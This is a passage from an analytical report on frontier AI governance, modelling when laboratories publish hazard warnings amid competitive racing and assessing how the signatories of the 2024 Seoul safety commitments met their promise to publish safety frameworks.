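B has more reason to speed up if it learns that A is advanced, but learning that the hazard is real makes speeding up riskier. The threshold *u* is the probability of A being advanced at which B breaks even by speeding up. Suppose speeding up adds 10 to B's payoff if A is advanced and nothing otherwise. Whether or not A is advanced, speeding up also subtracts 3, and the confirmed hazard subtracts an expected 2 more. B then breaks even when it thinks there is a 50% chance that A is advanced, so *u* = 0.5.

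A receives a reward *b* for publishing a warning, which includes the benefit to A of a lower accident risk and any outside reward, such as publicity or a subsidy. A also has a reporting cost, such as for validating the finding or removing sensitive details. Only A knows this cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *C*. If B speeds up, A loses *K_H* when A is advanced and *K_L* when it isn't. *K_H* is larger because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose.

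### What the laboratories do

Let *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.5, *K_H* = 2, *K_L* = 1 and *C* = 6. If B never sped up in response to warnings, advanced and less advanced laboratories would publish them equally often. B would then think a laboratory that published a warning had a 60% chance of being advanced, so speeding up would be worthwhile. If B always sped up in response, many advanced laboratories would stay silent. Most warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories, so speeding up wouldn't be worthwhile.

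The equilibrium, in which neither laboratory can do better by changing its behaviour, lies between these two cases. B speeds up after just enough warnings to keep its belief at exactly 50%, where it doesn't mind which it does. The probability of pursuit is *b* divided by a critical reward, which Ding calculates as

*K_H* + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K_H* − *K_L*) / (*q* − *u*) = 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 / 0.1 = 4.

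At a reward of 2, B therefore speeds up after half the warnings. An advanced laboratory expects to lose 1 from this, so it publishes only if its reporting cost is below 1. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose only 0.5, so it publishes if its cost is below 1.5. A laboratory with a reporting cost of 1.2 publishes the warning if it is behind but suppresses it if it is ahead, even though the evidence of danger is the same.

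| | Reward of 2 | Reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a hazard they find | 16.7% | 25% |
| Less advanced laboratories that do so | 25% | 37.5% |
| All hazards reported | 20% | 30% |
| B's belief that a laboratory that warns is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Warnings followed by pursuit | 50% | 75% |
| All hazards followed by pursuit | 10% | 22.5% |

A higher reward brings more warnings, but it also makes each one more likely to provoke the rival. If B continued to speed up only half the time, a reward of 3 would attract enough advanced laboratories to raise B's belief that a warning came from one of them to about 55%, and speeding up would be worthwhile every time. B therefore speeds up more often, which deters some of the advanced laboratories and brings its belief back to 50%. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see more of them, from the same mix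 of laboratories, and might miss that the race had become faster.

The belief stays constant only if B has a single threshold. When Ding allows rivals' costs to vary, a larger reward raises the belief slightly, but reporting and pursuit still increase together. If *q* is no higher than *u*, warnings don't provoke pursuit, because even a randomly chosen hazard finding wouldn't make the rival speed up.

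Complete silence is also possible if the reward is at most *K_L*, which is 1 in this example. Every laboratory stays silent because it expects B to treat any laboratory that speaks as advanced and to speed up. Ding argues that this outcome is fragile because less advanced laboratories would have more to gain from breaking the silence. B should therefore infer that the first warning came from one of them, and should not respond.

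If the law instead required laboratories to publish every hazard they found, B's belief after a report would be 60%, and B would always speed up. However, publication by every laboratory can slow them down if it covers progress as well as hazards. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. The laboratories slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none can get ahead. In Ding's model, B can still hope to gain by catching up, because A's technical advances remain private.

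### When a warning makes an accident less likely

Defenders who act on a warning lower the chance of an industry-wide accident, while a rival that speeds up in response raises it. In Ding's numerical example, the defenders lower the risk by 3 percentage points and the rival raises it by 4. With those figures, a warning lowers the risk on balance as long as the chance that the rival speeds up is below 75%.

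In the example above, a warning lowers the risk by an average of 1 point if the reward is 2, but has no average effect if the reward is 3. Rewards above 3 do more harm than good. The safest reward is 1.5 after accounting for hazards that nobody reports. At that reward, laboratories report only 15% of hazards, but rivals speed up after only 37.5% of the warnings.

Ding also shows that voluntary warnings lower accident risk if a laboratory's only reward for publishing them is its own greater safety. Reporting a hazard takes resources and may let rivals narrow the laboratory's lead, so it would publish only if it expected the warning to make an accident less likely. This reasoning is useful because it doesn't require anyone to measure the risk, but it does require the laboratory to judge the risk correctly.

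The guarantee no longer holds if a laboratory gains publicity, legal protection or a subsidy by publishing a warning, because it might then publish even if it expected the rival's response to do more harm than the defenders' response would prevent. The guarantee can also fail if a warning protects the laboratory's own users while the rival's pursuit endangers other people. A moderate subsidy can still reduce the risk when a laboratory bears only a small part of the harm from an accident, because it would otherwise report too few hazards.

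### What a confidential channel changes

Suppose A can also report a hazard to defenders without B finding out. The confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so its reward is 2.5 instead of 3. Less advanced laboratories still publish their warnings. Some advanced laboratories publish while others report confidentially, and the chance of pursuit after a public warning drops from 75% to 25%. An advanced laboratory that publishes therefore gains 0.5 more than it would from a confidential report but has a 25% chance of losing 2, so the two options are equally good.

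In equilibrium, public warnings keep their value as a sign of progress even when advanced laboratories have another channel, and B's belief that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory stays at 50%. If B concluded that only less advanced laboratories were publishing warnings, it would stop responding to them, and advanced laboratories would return to the public channel for the higher reward.

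Public warnings now cover 36.7% of hazards, up from 30%, and confidential reports cover another 6.7%. Pursuit follows 9.2% of hazards, down from 22.5%. If a confidential report lowers accident risk by 1 point and the other risk figures stay the same, the average risk reduction per hazard rises from zero to 0.8 points.

These gains depend on B not learning that A has made a report, which is harder to ensure than keeping technical details private. Both channels must also be worth using. If laboratories could report only in confidence, and that channel reached very few defenders, public warnings might be safer despite the pursuit they provoke.

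Ding's model covers warnings, not published constraints. A developer can publish a constraint long before it has found a hazard or has any progress to reveal. But announcing that a constraint has taken effect can reveal progress, much as a warning can. When OpenAI explained in August why it was slowing work on Astra, it gave rivals a strong hint about Astra's abilities. A company that expects to make such announcements might hesitate to publish the constraint at all, but Ding's model doesn't cover that decision.

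### The Claude Mythos Preview warning

Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access and up to $100 million in usage credits to a group of technology and financial companies and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

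Anthropic made the warning partly verifiable without helping attackers. It gave details of some flaws that developers had already patched. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. The code doesn't reveal the document's contents, but anyone can later confirm that the full document matches it.

Unlike in Ding's model, rivals didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from its warning, because Anthropic also published benchmark results. It reported that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a variety of coding tasks. Anthropic could have left most of those results out, so it presumably didn't regard news of its progress only as a disadvantage, since customers, investors and recruits also read such announcements.

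According to Ding, Sam Altman described the presentation as "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview that month. But Willison (2026), writing on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for restricting the model. The hazard could be real and the publicity also valuable. Participants could also pay to keep using the model after the credits ran out. Such benefits would count as outside rewards in Ding's model, so Anthropic's willingness to publish does not by itself show that the warning reduced the risk of an accident.

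A confidential warning might not have kept the news from rivals either. Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models, were among Anthropic's launch partners. Sometimes the companies best placed to fix widely used software are also the competitors a developer most wants to hide its progress from.

OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving vetted security professionals access to its models on 14 April, a week after the announcement. The expansion was not necessarily an attempt to catch up with Anthropic, because the programme had existed since February and, as Ding notes, wider access for defenders is different from faster research. Ding also cautions that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. That would require comparing what OpenAI did after 7 April with the training, computing and release plans it had made before then.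 Even if OpenAI did speed up, it could have been responding to the benchmark scores rather than the warning.

The prediction that advanced laboratories withhold more is even harder to test, because it concerns warnings that nobody published. Ding proposes that an oversight body or outside evaluator keep confidential records of every required test, so that researchers could compare them with the public warnings.

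There is better evidence that OpenAI responds to news of progress elsewhere. Ding cites the company's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough. This supports the assumption that a developer may redirect its research quickly when it thinks someone else is ahead. But the rumours were about mathematics and included no confirmed hazard, and in Ding's model a confirmed hazard is what gives a rival a reason to hold back.

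## What did the Seoul commitments require, and which signatories met them?

Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish a safety framework with a risk threshold and a condition for stopping. Sixteen signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined in February 2025. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, two had published a substitute and six had published nothing. Half of the twelve frameworks lacked a risk threshold or a condition for stopping.

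### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. The text (AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) has eight paragraphs grouped under three outcomes: companies will manage the risks of their most capable models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be appropriately transparent about it to outsiders.

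Most of the commitments concern managing risk. Each company agreed to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The company chooses these thresholds itself, with input from trusted actors such as its home government. It can define them by the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model. But it has to explain its choice and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so outsiders can reasonably expect the thresholds to be precise.

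The company must then set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguards can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This published constraint is demanding on paper, because it covers development as well as release and makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. In practice, its strength depends on the company, which sets the threshold, tests the model and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

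On accountability, the companies promised only to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and to keep reviewing their internal governance. On transparency, they promised to report publicly on how they were carrying out these and the earlier commitments. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their AI systems, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

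Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publish the change and their reasons for it.

### What the text lets companies withhold

A company may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Proprietary cost is thus a valid reason not to publish under the agreement. Each company decides for itself whether that cost outweighs the public benefit, and nobody reviews its decision. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including its home government, but only "as appropriate".

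This exception covers information about how a company implements its commitments, but not the separate promise to publish a framework. A company could therefore cite commercial sensitivity to justify leaving out test results or security details, but hardly to justify publishing nothing. Nine companies have published their thresholds, which weakens the argument that the thresholds themselves are too sensitive to publish.

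Signatories whose models are well behind the best ones have a better excuse. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so these companies could say that they have nothing to assess. But the text names every signatory as a company that will publish a framework and doesn't exempt those without a frontier model.

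### A deadline without a penalty

The companies agreed to publish by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This gave the original signatories just under nine months.

The text describes the commitments as voluntary, sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and assigns no organisation to check compliance. Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

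There was already some reason to doubt that voluntary promises would be enough. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four leading developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. According to Computer Weekly, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to provide that access.

### The twenty signatories

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks in December 2025. The table below adds the month each first appeared and the later status of the companies that had published none. An asterisk marks the four companies that joined in February 2025.

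| Signatory | Document | First published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Before signing |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Before signing |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Before signing |
| Magic* | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | Before signing |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Mid-2024 | Before the deadline |
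| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | By the deadline |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | By the deadline |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | By the deadline |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | By the deadline |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | By the deadline |
| Nvidia* | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Within weeks of joining |
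| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | Late, after a draft on time |
| IBM | Summary of existing AI governance | By March 2025 | Substitute |
| Samsung Electronics | On-device AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Substitute |
| Mistral AI | None | – | Absent in June 2026 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | None | – | Absent in June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | None | – | Absent in early 2026 |
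| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | None | – | Absent in early 2026 |
| MiniMax* | None | – | Absent in early 2026 |
| 01.AI* | None | – | Absent in early 2026 |

The August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before the Seoul summit. The commitments therefore cannot have prompted these policies, which the companies released without any assurance that others would follow.

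Of the thirteen other original signatories, only Naver published a framework in 2024. Five more published theirs in the month of the Paris summit, when xAI also posted its draft. This timing suggests that the deadline influenced the companies even though nobody could punish them for missing it.

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025), which cited an update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Paris summit opened three days later, so it would be unfair to call MiniMax and 01.AI late on that day, but by December they had had ten months. MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu are the only Chinese signatories, and none of them has a framework on METR's list.

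IBM and Samsung are harder to classify because both published documents in response to the commitments, but neither document is what the company had promised. In March 2025, METR (2025) mentioned in a footnote that both had published "similar documents". By December, METR had put them in a separate category. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

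### The missing frameworks in 2026

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which refers to events in February 2026, lists the same six companies that METR does as having published no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers only two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu, and also records no framework for either.

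Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have an unpublished framework that regulators can read, but this would not fulfil the Seoul commitment to publish one.

Sources have disagreed about whether Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, published a safety framework. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded the framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR's list from about the same time does not include it. In its 2026 edition, the institute reversed its earlier entry and recommended that Z.ai publish a full framework.

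The earlier entry may refer to a different set of AI safety commitments, which a Chinese government research institute published and Zhipu (Z.ai) signed. The 2026 index lists these commitments under the company's name, but only for reference. They are general promises rather than a company framework, so Zhipu belongs with the companies that haven't published one.

### xAI's draft and final version

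xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date in May. The final version is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months after the Seoul deadline, and it was still the current one in June 2026.

xAI's final version was weaker than its draft in several respects. Stelling and colleagues found that the draft committed xAI to having outside specialists test its safeguards. The final version says only that xAI "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also said xAI would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but the final version says it "may notify" them.

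The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped. In July 2025, between the draft and the final version, xAI released its Grok 4 model, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The company never had to apply those thresholds to Grok 4 under a finished policy, though the timing doesn't prove that it removed them because of the model.

xAI published its draft on time, but its final version was late and promised less. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI gave no clear justification for the changes. The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach only if they explain why, so this is a separate failing from the lateness, and classifying xAI by date alone would miss it.

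### Which frameworks are thin?

In its December 2025 count, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that six of the twelve frameworks lack elements the Seoul commitments asked for, such as risk thresholds or conditions for stopping.

That count is generous because a vague threshold counts the same as an exact one. Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI tried to measure how much detail each framework gives by scoring all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. SaferAI had also used 65 criteria in an earlier round of scoring, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered that July.

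The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how the company finds known and unknown risks, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model is too dangerous.
- **Risk treatment:** its security, its safeguards against misuse, and its checks that they work.
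- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what outsiders learn.

For each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter, 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, or one of five scores in between. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

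The table shows the results alongside the missing elements and the grades that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave safety frameworks in 2026. A dash marks companies the institute did not assess.

| Company | Score on 65 criteria | Elements missing | 2026 index grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | None | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | None | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | None | – |
| Meta | 21% | None | C− |
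| Google DeepMind | 20% | None | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | None | – |
| Amazon | 18% | Condition for halting development | – |
| xAI | 16% | Condition for halting development | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Thresholds; condition for halting deployment | – |
| Magic | 11% | Condition for halting deployment | – |
| Naver | 10% | Thresholds; condition for halting development | – |
| Cohere | 8% | Thresholds; conditions for halting either | – |

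The median score is 18%. The six frameworks with nothing missing also have the six highest scores, although Amazon ties with Microsoft. METR and SaferAI used very different methods, so their agreement makes it more likely that the thin frameworks really are thinner.

### The best existing practices combined

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. Such a company would score 47% for risk identification, 39% for analysis, 54% for treatment and 75% for governance. Its average would be 54%, three times the median.

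At least one company has already published each practice in the composite, so it is hard to argue that such commitments can't be written. But a company that adopted them all would be accepting the strictest published limit on every point, while each of its rivals accepted only some of them. The 54% figure doesn't measure any disadvantage this would create, and Stelling and colleagues don't cover the effects of competition.

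The gap between the median and the best practice is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could copy now. The gap is narrowest in risk analysis, where even the best-practice composite scores only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. If so, a low score in governance is more clearly a company's own choice than a low score in risk analysis.

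Some of the best practices come from companies that don't build the most capable models. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For example, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promises annual external audits and is the only one of the twelve with a formal management committee for AI risk. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place.

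Stelling and colleagues also point out that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. A company gives up little by promising to stop at a dangerous level of capability if its models are nowhere near that level.

### How the frameworks compare with the Seoul promises

SaferAI's standard is stricter than the Seoul text, which never mentions internal auditors or executive risk officers. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean a company has kept 18% of its promises. Some of SaferAI's criteria, however, correspond closely to what the signatories agreed to do.

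For example, none of the twelve companies sets a threshold for intolerable risk that combines the severity of an outcome with its probability. OpenAI counts an outcome as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For certain kinds of misuse, xAI uses more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company says what probability of such an event it would accept.

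Capability thresholds are mostly vague too. Eight companies score 10% or less for quantifying them, and many rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is more specific. A model meets it by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. An outsider with OpenAI's data could check that, but it is much harder to check whether uplift is meaningful. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to tell when a model has breached a threshold, so some thresholds that pass METR's test may still fall short.

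The highest score for a company's policy on stopping when safeguards are inadequate is 50%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. xAI's commitment is heavily hedged, though. It says the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". METR doesn't count this as a condition for halting development. The two assessments therefore disagree about whether xAI's policy contains the most important promise in the Seoul text.

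The signatories also promised robust security for unreleased model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Amazon scores 74% for its security measures, which it describes in nearly three pages. Naver and xAI score zero. xAI says it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" but doesn't describe them. Amazon has shown that a company can say a good deal about its security, although the need for secrecy might be a legitimate reason to say little.

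Companies are also expected to give trusted actors the details they withhold from the public. Anthropic and G42 score 90% for specifying what they will share and with whom. Seven of the twelve score 25% or less, including OpenAI at 10%, because they either don't say what they will share or hedge with words such as "may" and "aim to". Most frameworks therefore give little assurance that governments will see the details withheld from the public.

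### Other graders, other results

The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories against the Seoul promise shortly after the deadline. On 19 February 2025, it announced that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to fulfil every component (The Midas Project, 2025). Anthropic received the highest grade, a B−, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project also found vague and incomplete risk thresholds even among companies with frameworks.

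ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, reports that, by the tracker's assessment, six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. Those numbers fit the table of signatories, in which ten of the original sixteen had published a framework or a draft by then, four had published nothing and two had published substitutes.

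Meta's results vary by assessment. It published by the deadline, and its framework has all the core elements on METR's list, but The Midas Project found that it failed at least one component. Meta also scores slightly above Google DeepMind on SaferAI's criteria but below it in the 2026 index. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit written commitments. For instance, Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail, while Google DeepMind more often uses discretionary wording. Other assessments also credit companies for safety research and for reports on particular models.

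The one-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind is too small to mean much. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the total, so three such changes would reverse the two companies' order. The difference between Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% is far too large to come from a few such changes.

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute convened seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, only four of which concern safety frameworks. Reviewers could set their own weights for the indicators within each category, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic ranked first overall with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These overall grades are a poor measure of which signatories met the Seoul commitments because they also reflect factors such as military use and whistleblower protection.

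The grades for frameworks are more relevant. xAI, which has published a framework, got a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not, each got a D−, and the reviewers gave both some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Alibaba Cloud has not signed the Seoul commitments either. A developer that cared only about this grade would have gained very little by publishing a framework as thin as xAI's.

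The index is also not fully independent of SaferAI's work. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. Both place Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

### What the documents leave out

A score also applies only to the version the graders read. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and METR has since indexed five newer versions, up to 3.4. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. All four had published their policies by the Seoul deadline, so a company can meet the deadline and later weaken or drop its most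 important commitment.

Even an up-to-date score measures only what a company has written. A company that publishes detailed promises will score well even if it ignores them, and strong internal controls will not save a company with a brief framework from a bad score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also note that, under their criteria, a company gets credit for having a capability threshold even if it is so high that a dangerous model would not reach it.

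xAI shows how far documents and conduct can diverge. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a standard report on a model's testing and limits, despite having committed to share evaluation results. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute recorded xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", on the basis of the company's own answers to a survey. In 2026 xAI didn't return the survey, and the Future of Life Institute changed the entry to "in progress". Only someone with access to the company's internal records could say which description was closer to the truth.

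## Why did several signatories publish late or thin frameworks?

xAI's late and weakened framework looks like something a company would write if it feared falling behind. But fear of rivals is only one of at least eight possible reasons for late, thin or missing frameworks, and several of the others would apply even to a company with no competitors. Companies have said very little about their own reasons, so most of the evidence comes from comparing who published, when they did so and what they left out.

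### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Who should publish late or not at all | What frameworks should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing helps rivals | Companies with the closest rivals | Details that rivals could use |
| The company has no dangerous models | Companies far behind the frontier | Thresholds for catastrophic risks |
| The safety staff is too small | Start-ups, and companies that spend little on safety | Anything that takes expert work |
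| Promises create legal risk | Companies with the most to lose in court | Firm wording |
| The company lets anyone download its models | Companies whose best models are downloadable | Limits that apply after release |
| The science of thresholds is unsettled | No particular group | Measurements of risk, in every framework alike |
| Nobody punishes a default | Any company that finds publishing inconvenient | Whatever is expensive to promise |
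| Governments lost interest in safety | Companies still without a framework in February 2025 | Catastrophic risks |

These explanations can combine. A small company with no dangerous models, for example, has two reasons to put the work off. None of the twenty signatories faced a penalty, which explains why a fairly minor inconvenience might be enough to stop a company publishing. But because this was true of all of them, it can't explain why they behaved differently.

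### The closest competitors published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published frameworks before they signed, even though they were competing for the lead. Meta and xAI, which also build some of the most capable models, took longer, but all five companies now have a framework. Only seven of the other fifteen signatories have one. This is not what we would expect if companies were worried mainly about helping their rivals, because they should then be most reluctant to publish when those rivals are close.

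Competition doesn't simply keep companies from publishing, but it could still affect disclosure in subtler ways. The leaders gave up little by publishing in 2023 and early 2024, while their limits were still far off, and they may have hoped it would win over recruits or regulators.

Perhaps each company instead copies its nearest rivals, as in an assurance game. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the American leaders all published frameworks and that none of the three Chinese signatories did. But companies in the same country also share a government, a legal system and a business culture, any of which could produce the same pattern.

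Mistral, the French developer, is a better test because it didn't follow its rivals. Most of its Western competitors had published frameworks by March 2025, including Cohere, another fairly small company that sells to businesses, but Mistral still hadn't published one in June 2026. If it had only been waiting for others to go first, it would have published long before then. Not publishing is what we would expect from a company in a prisoner's dilemma, but also from one that saw no point in publishing a framework.

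### The deadline mattered

Of the seven original signatories that published a first framework or draft between June 2024 and February 2025, all but Naver did so in the final month. If each had been equally likely to publish in any of those nine months, the chance of at least six choosing February would be about 1 in 84,000. The companies could see what the others were doing, so they weren't acting independently, but imitation alone would not explain why they clustered in the month that the agreement named.

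The bunching also ended abruptly. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies had announced more than half of the existing frameworks that year. METR's lists show that those announcements came in the first three months, if xAI's draft counts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the same twelve companies in its March and December 2025 editions.

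A deadline can stop a company from putting off a dull task. It can also help the company predict when its rivals will publish, so that it doesn't have to go first and alone. Publication dates can't show which of these happened in February 2025, so the deadline effect is compatible with a fear of rivals, provided that companies feared being the only one to publish.

Haste doesn't explain the thin frameworks well. Naver and Magic published theirs months before the deadline but still received two of the three lowest scores in SaferAI's assessment.

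### The turn at Paris

Governments were less interested in the promise by the time the deadline arrived. Britain had limited its 2023 summit to about 100 people and focused on safety. France invited more than 1,000, focused on adoption and investment, and announced over €109 billion in commitments, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that hasty legislation could kill AI.

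The organisers also excluded from the Paris programme any follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks in time for the summit, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the commentary, had a professional interest in the subject because he also co-wrote SaferAI's assessment of the frameworks. But CSIS similarly reports that none of the signatories presented its framework at the summit, though many had kept their promise, and that they talked about innovation and new products instead.

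A post that OpenAI (2025) published three days before the summit has much the same emphasis. It begins with economic growth and French business customers. Later in the post, OpenAI says it has prepared a detailed report on its voluntary commitments "in anticipation of the summit" and will update its Preparedness Framework later in the year. OpenAI evidently still treated the summit as an occasion to account for its safety work.

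The political turn can't easily explain why some companies missed the deadline, because six others published a framework or draft in the same month and under the same conditions. It more plausibly explains why those companies never caught up. Nobody in Paris asked them for their frameworks, and a company that published one in April or May could expect very little attention. Nvidia is a partial exception, since it joined only three days before the summit and still published within weeks.

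*Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that some speakers in Paris saw another problem, which was that several overlapping commitments were making work for developers and producing patchy results. Paperwork doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because the companies that did more of it elsewhere seem to have had more time for the Seoul framework, not less. Among the companies that the Future of Life Institute assessed in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also filed substantive reports under a separate G7 scheme, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had filed none.

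### Zhipu: nothing to release yet

In a July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, safe and under control. Zhipu said that it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models "have not yet reached the level of AGI." This plan was different from the one Zhipu had promised in Seoul.

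In answer to a separate question about the Seoul framework in the same survey, Zhipu ticked the option for a framework that was published and being implemented. Its AGI answer therefore doesn't explain the missing framework, because Zhipu was telling the institute that it had already published one.

Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, changed both answers a year later, in the 2026 survey. It said that it had no official framework "(yet)". It still had an unpublished AGI plan, but its reason for not publishing was now that the field was developing rapidly and that there were "many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions". The year before, it had said that it had no models that needed such a plan. It did not mention rivals either time. Since the reason changed while the plan stayed private, it is hard to give either reason much weight.

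Zhipu was somewhat more guarded about its staff, telling the institute in 2025 that the size of its technical safety teams was "company confidential". That answer is at least consistent with a fear of revealing sensitive information. In 2026 it disclosed a team of more than ten people working on immediate product safety.

A Chinese company may also publish late or say little because it sees its government, not the public, as the proper audience. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautions that voluntary self-governance and information-sharing are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. In the 2025 survey, Zhipu said its policy was to notify a regulator if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk, while OpenAI and xAI said they had no written requirement to tell anyone outside the company.

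Zhipu may also have considered the promise partly fulfilled. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the domestic safety commitments in China strongly resembled those made in Seoul, including promises to test for severe threats and be open about what models can do. All this is inference, since Zhipu hasn't said so. Signing seems to have made no difference among Chinese developers, because DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the Seoul commitments, have published no frameworks either.

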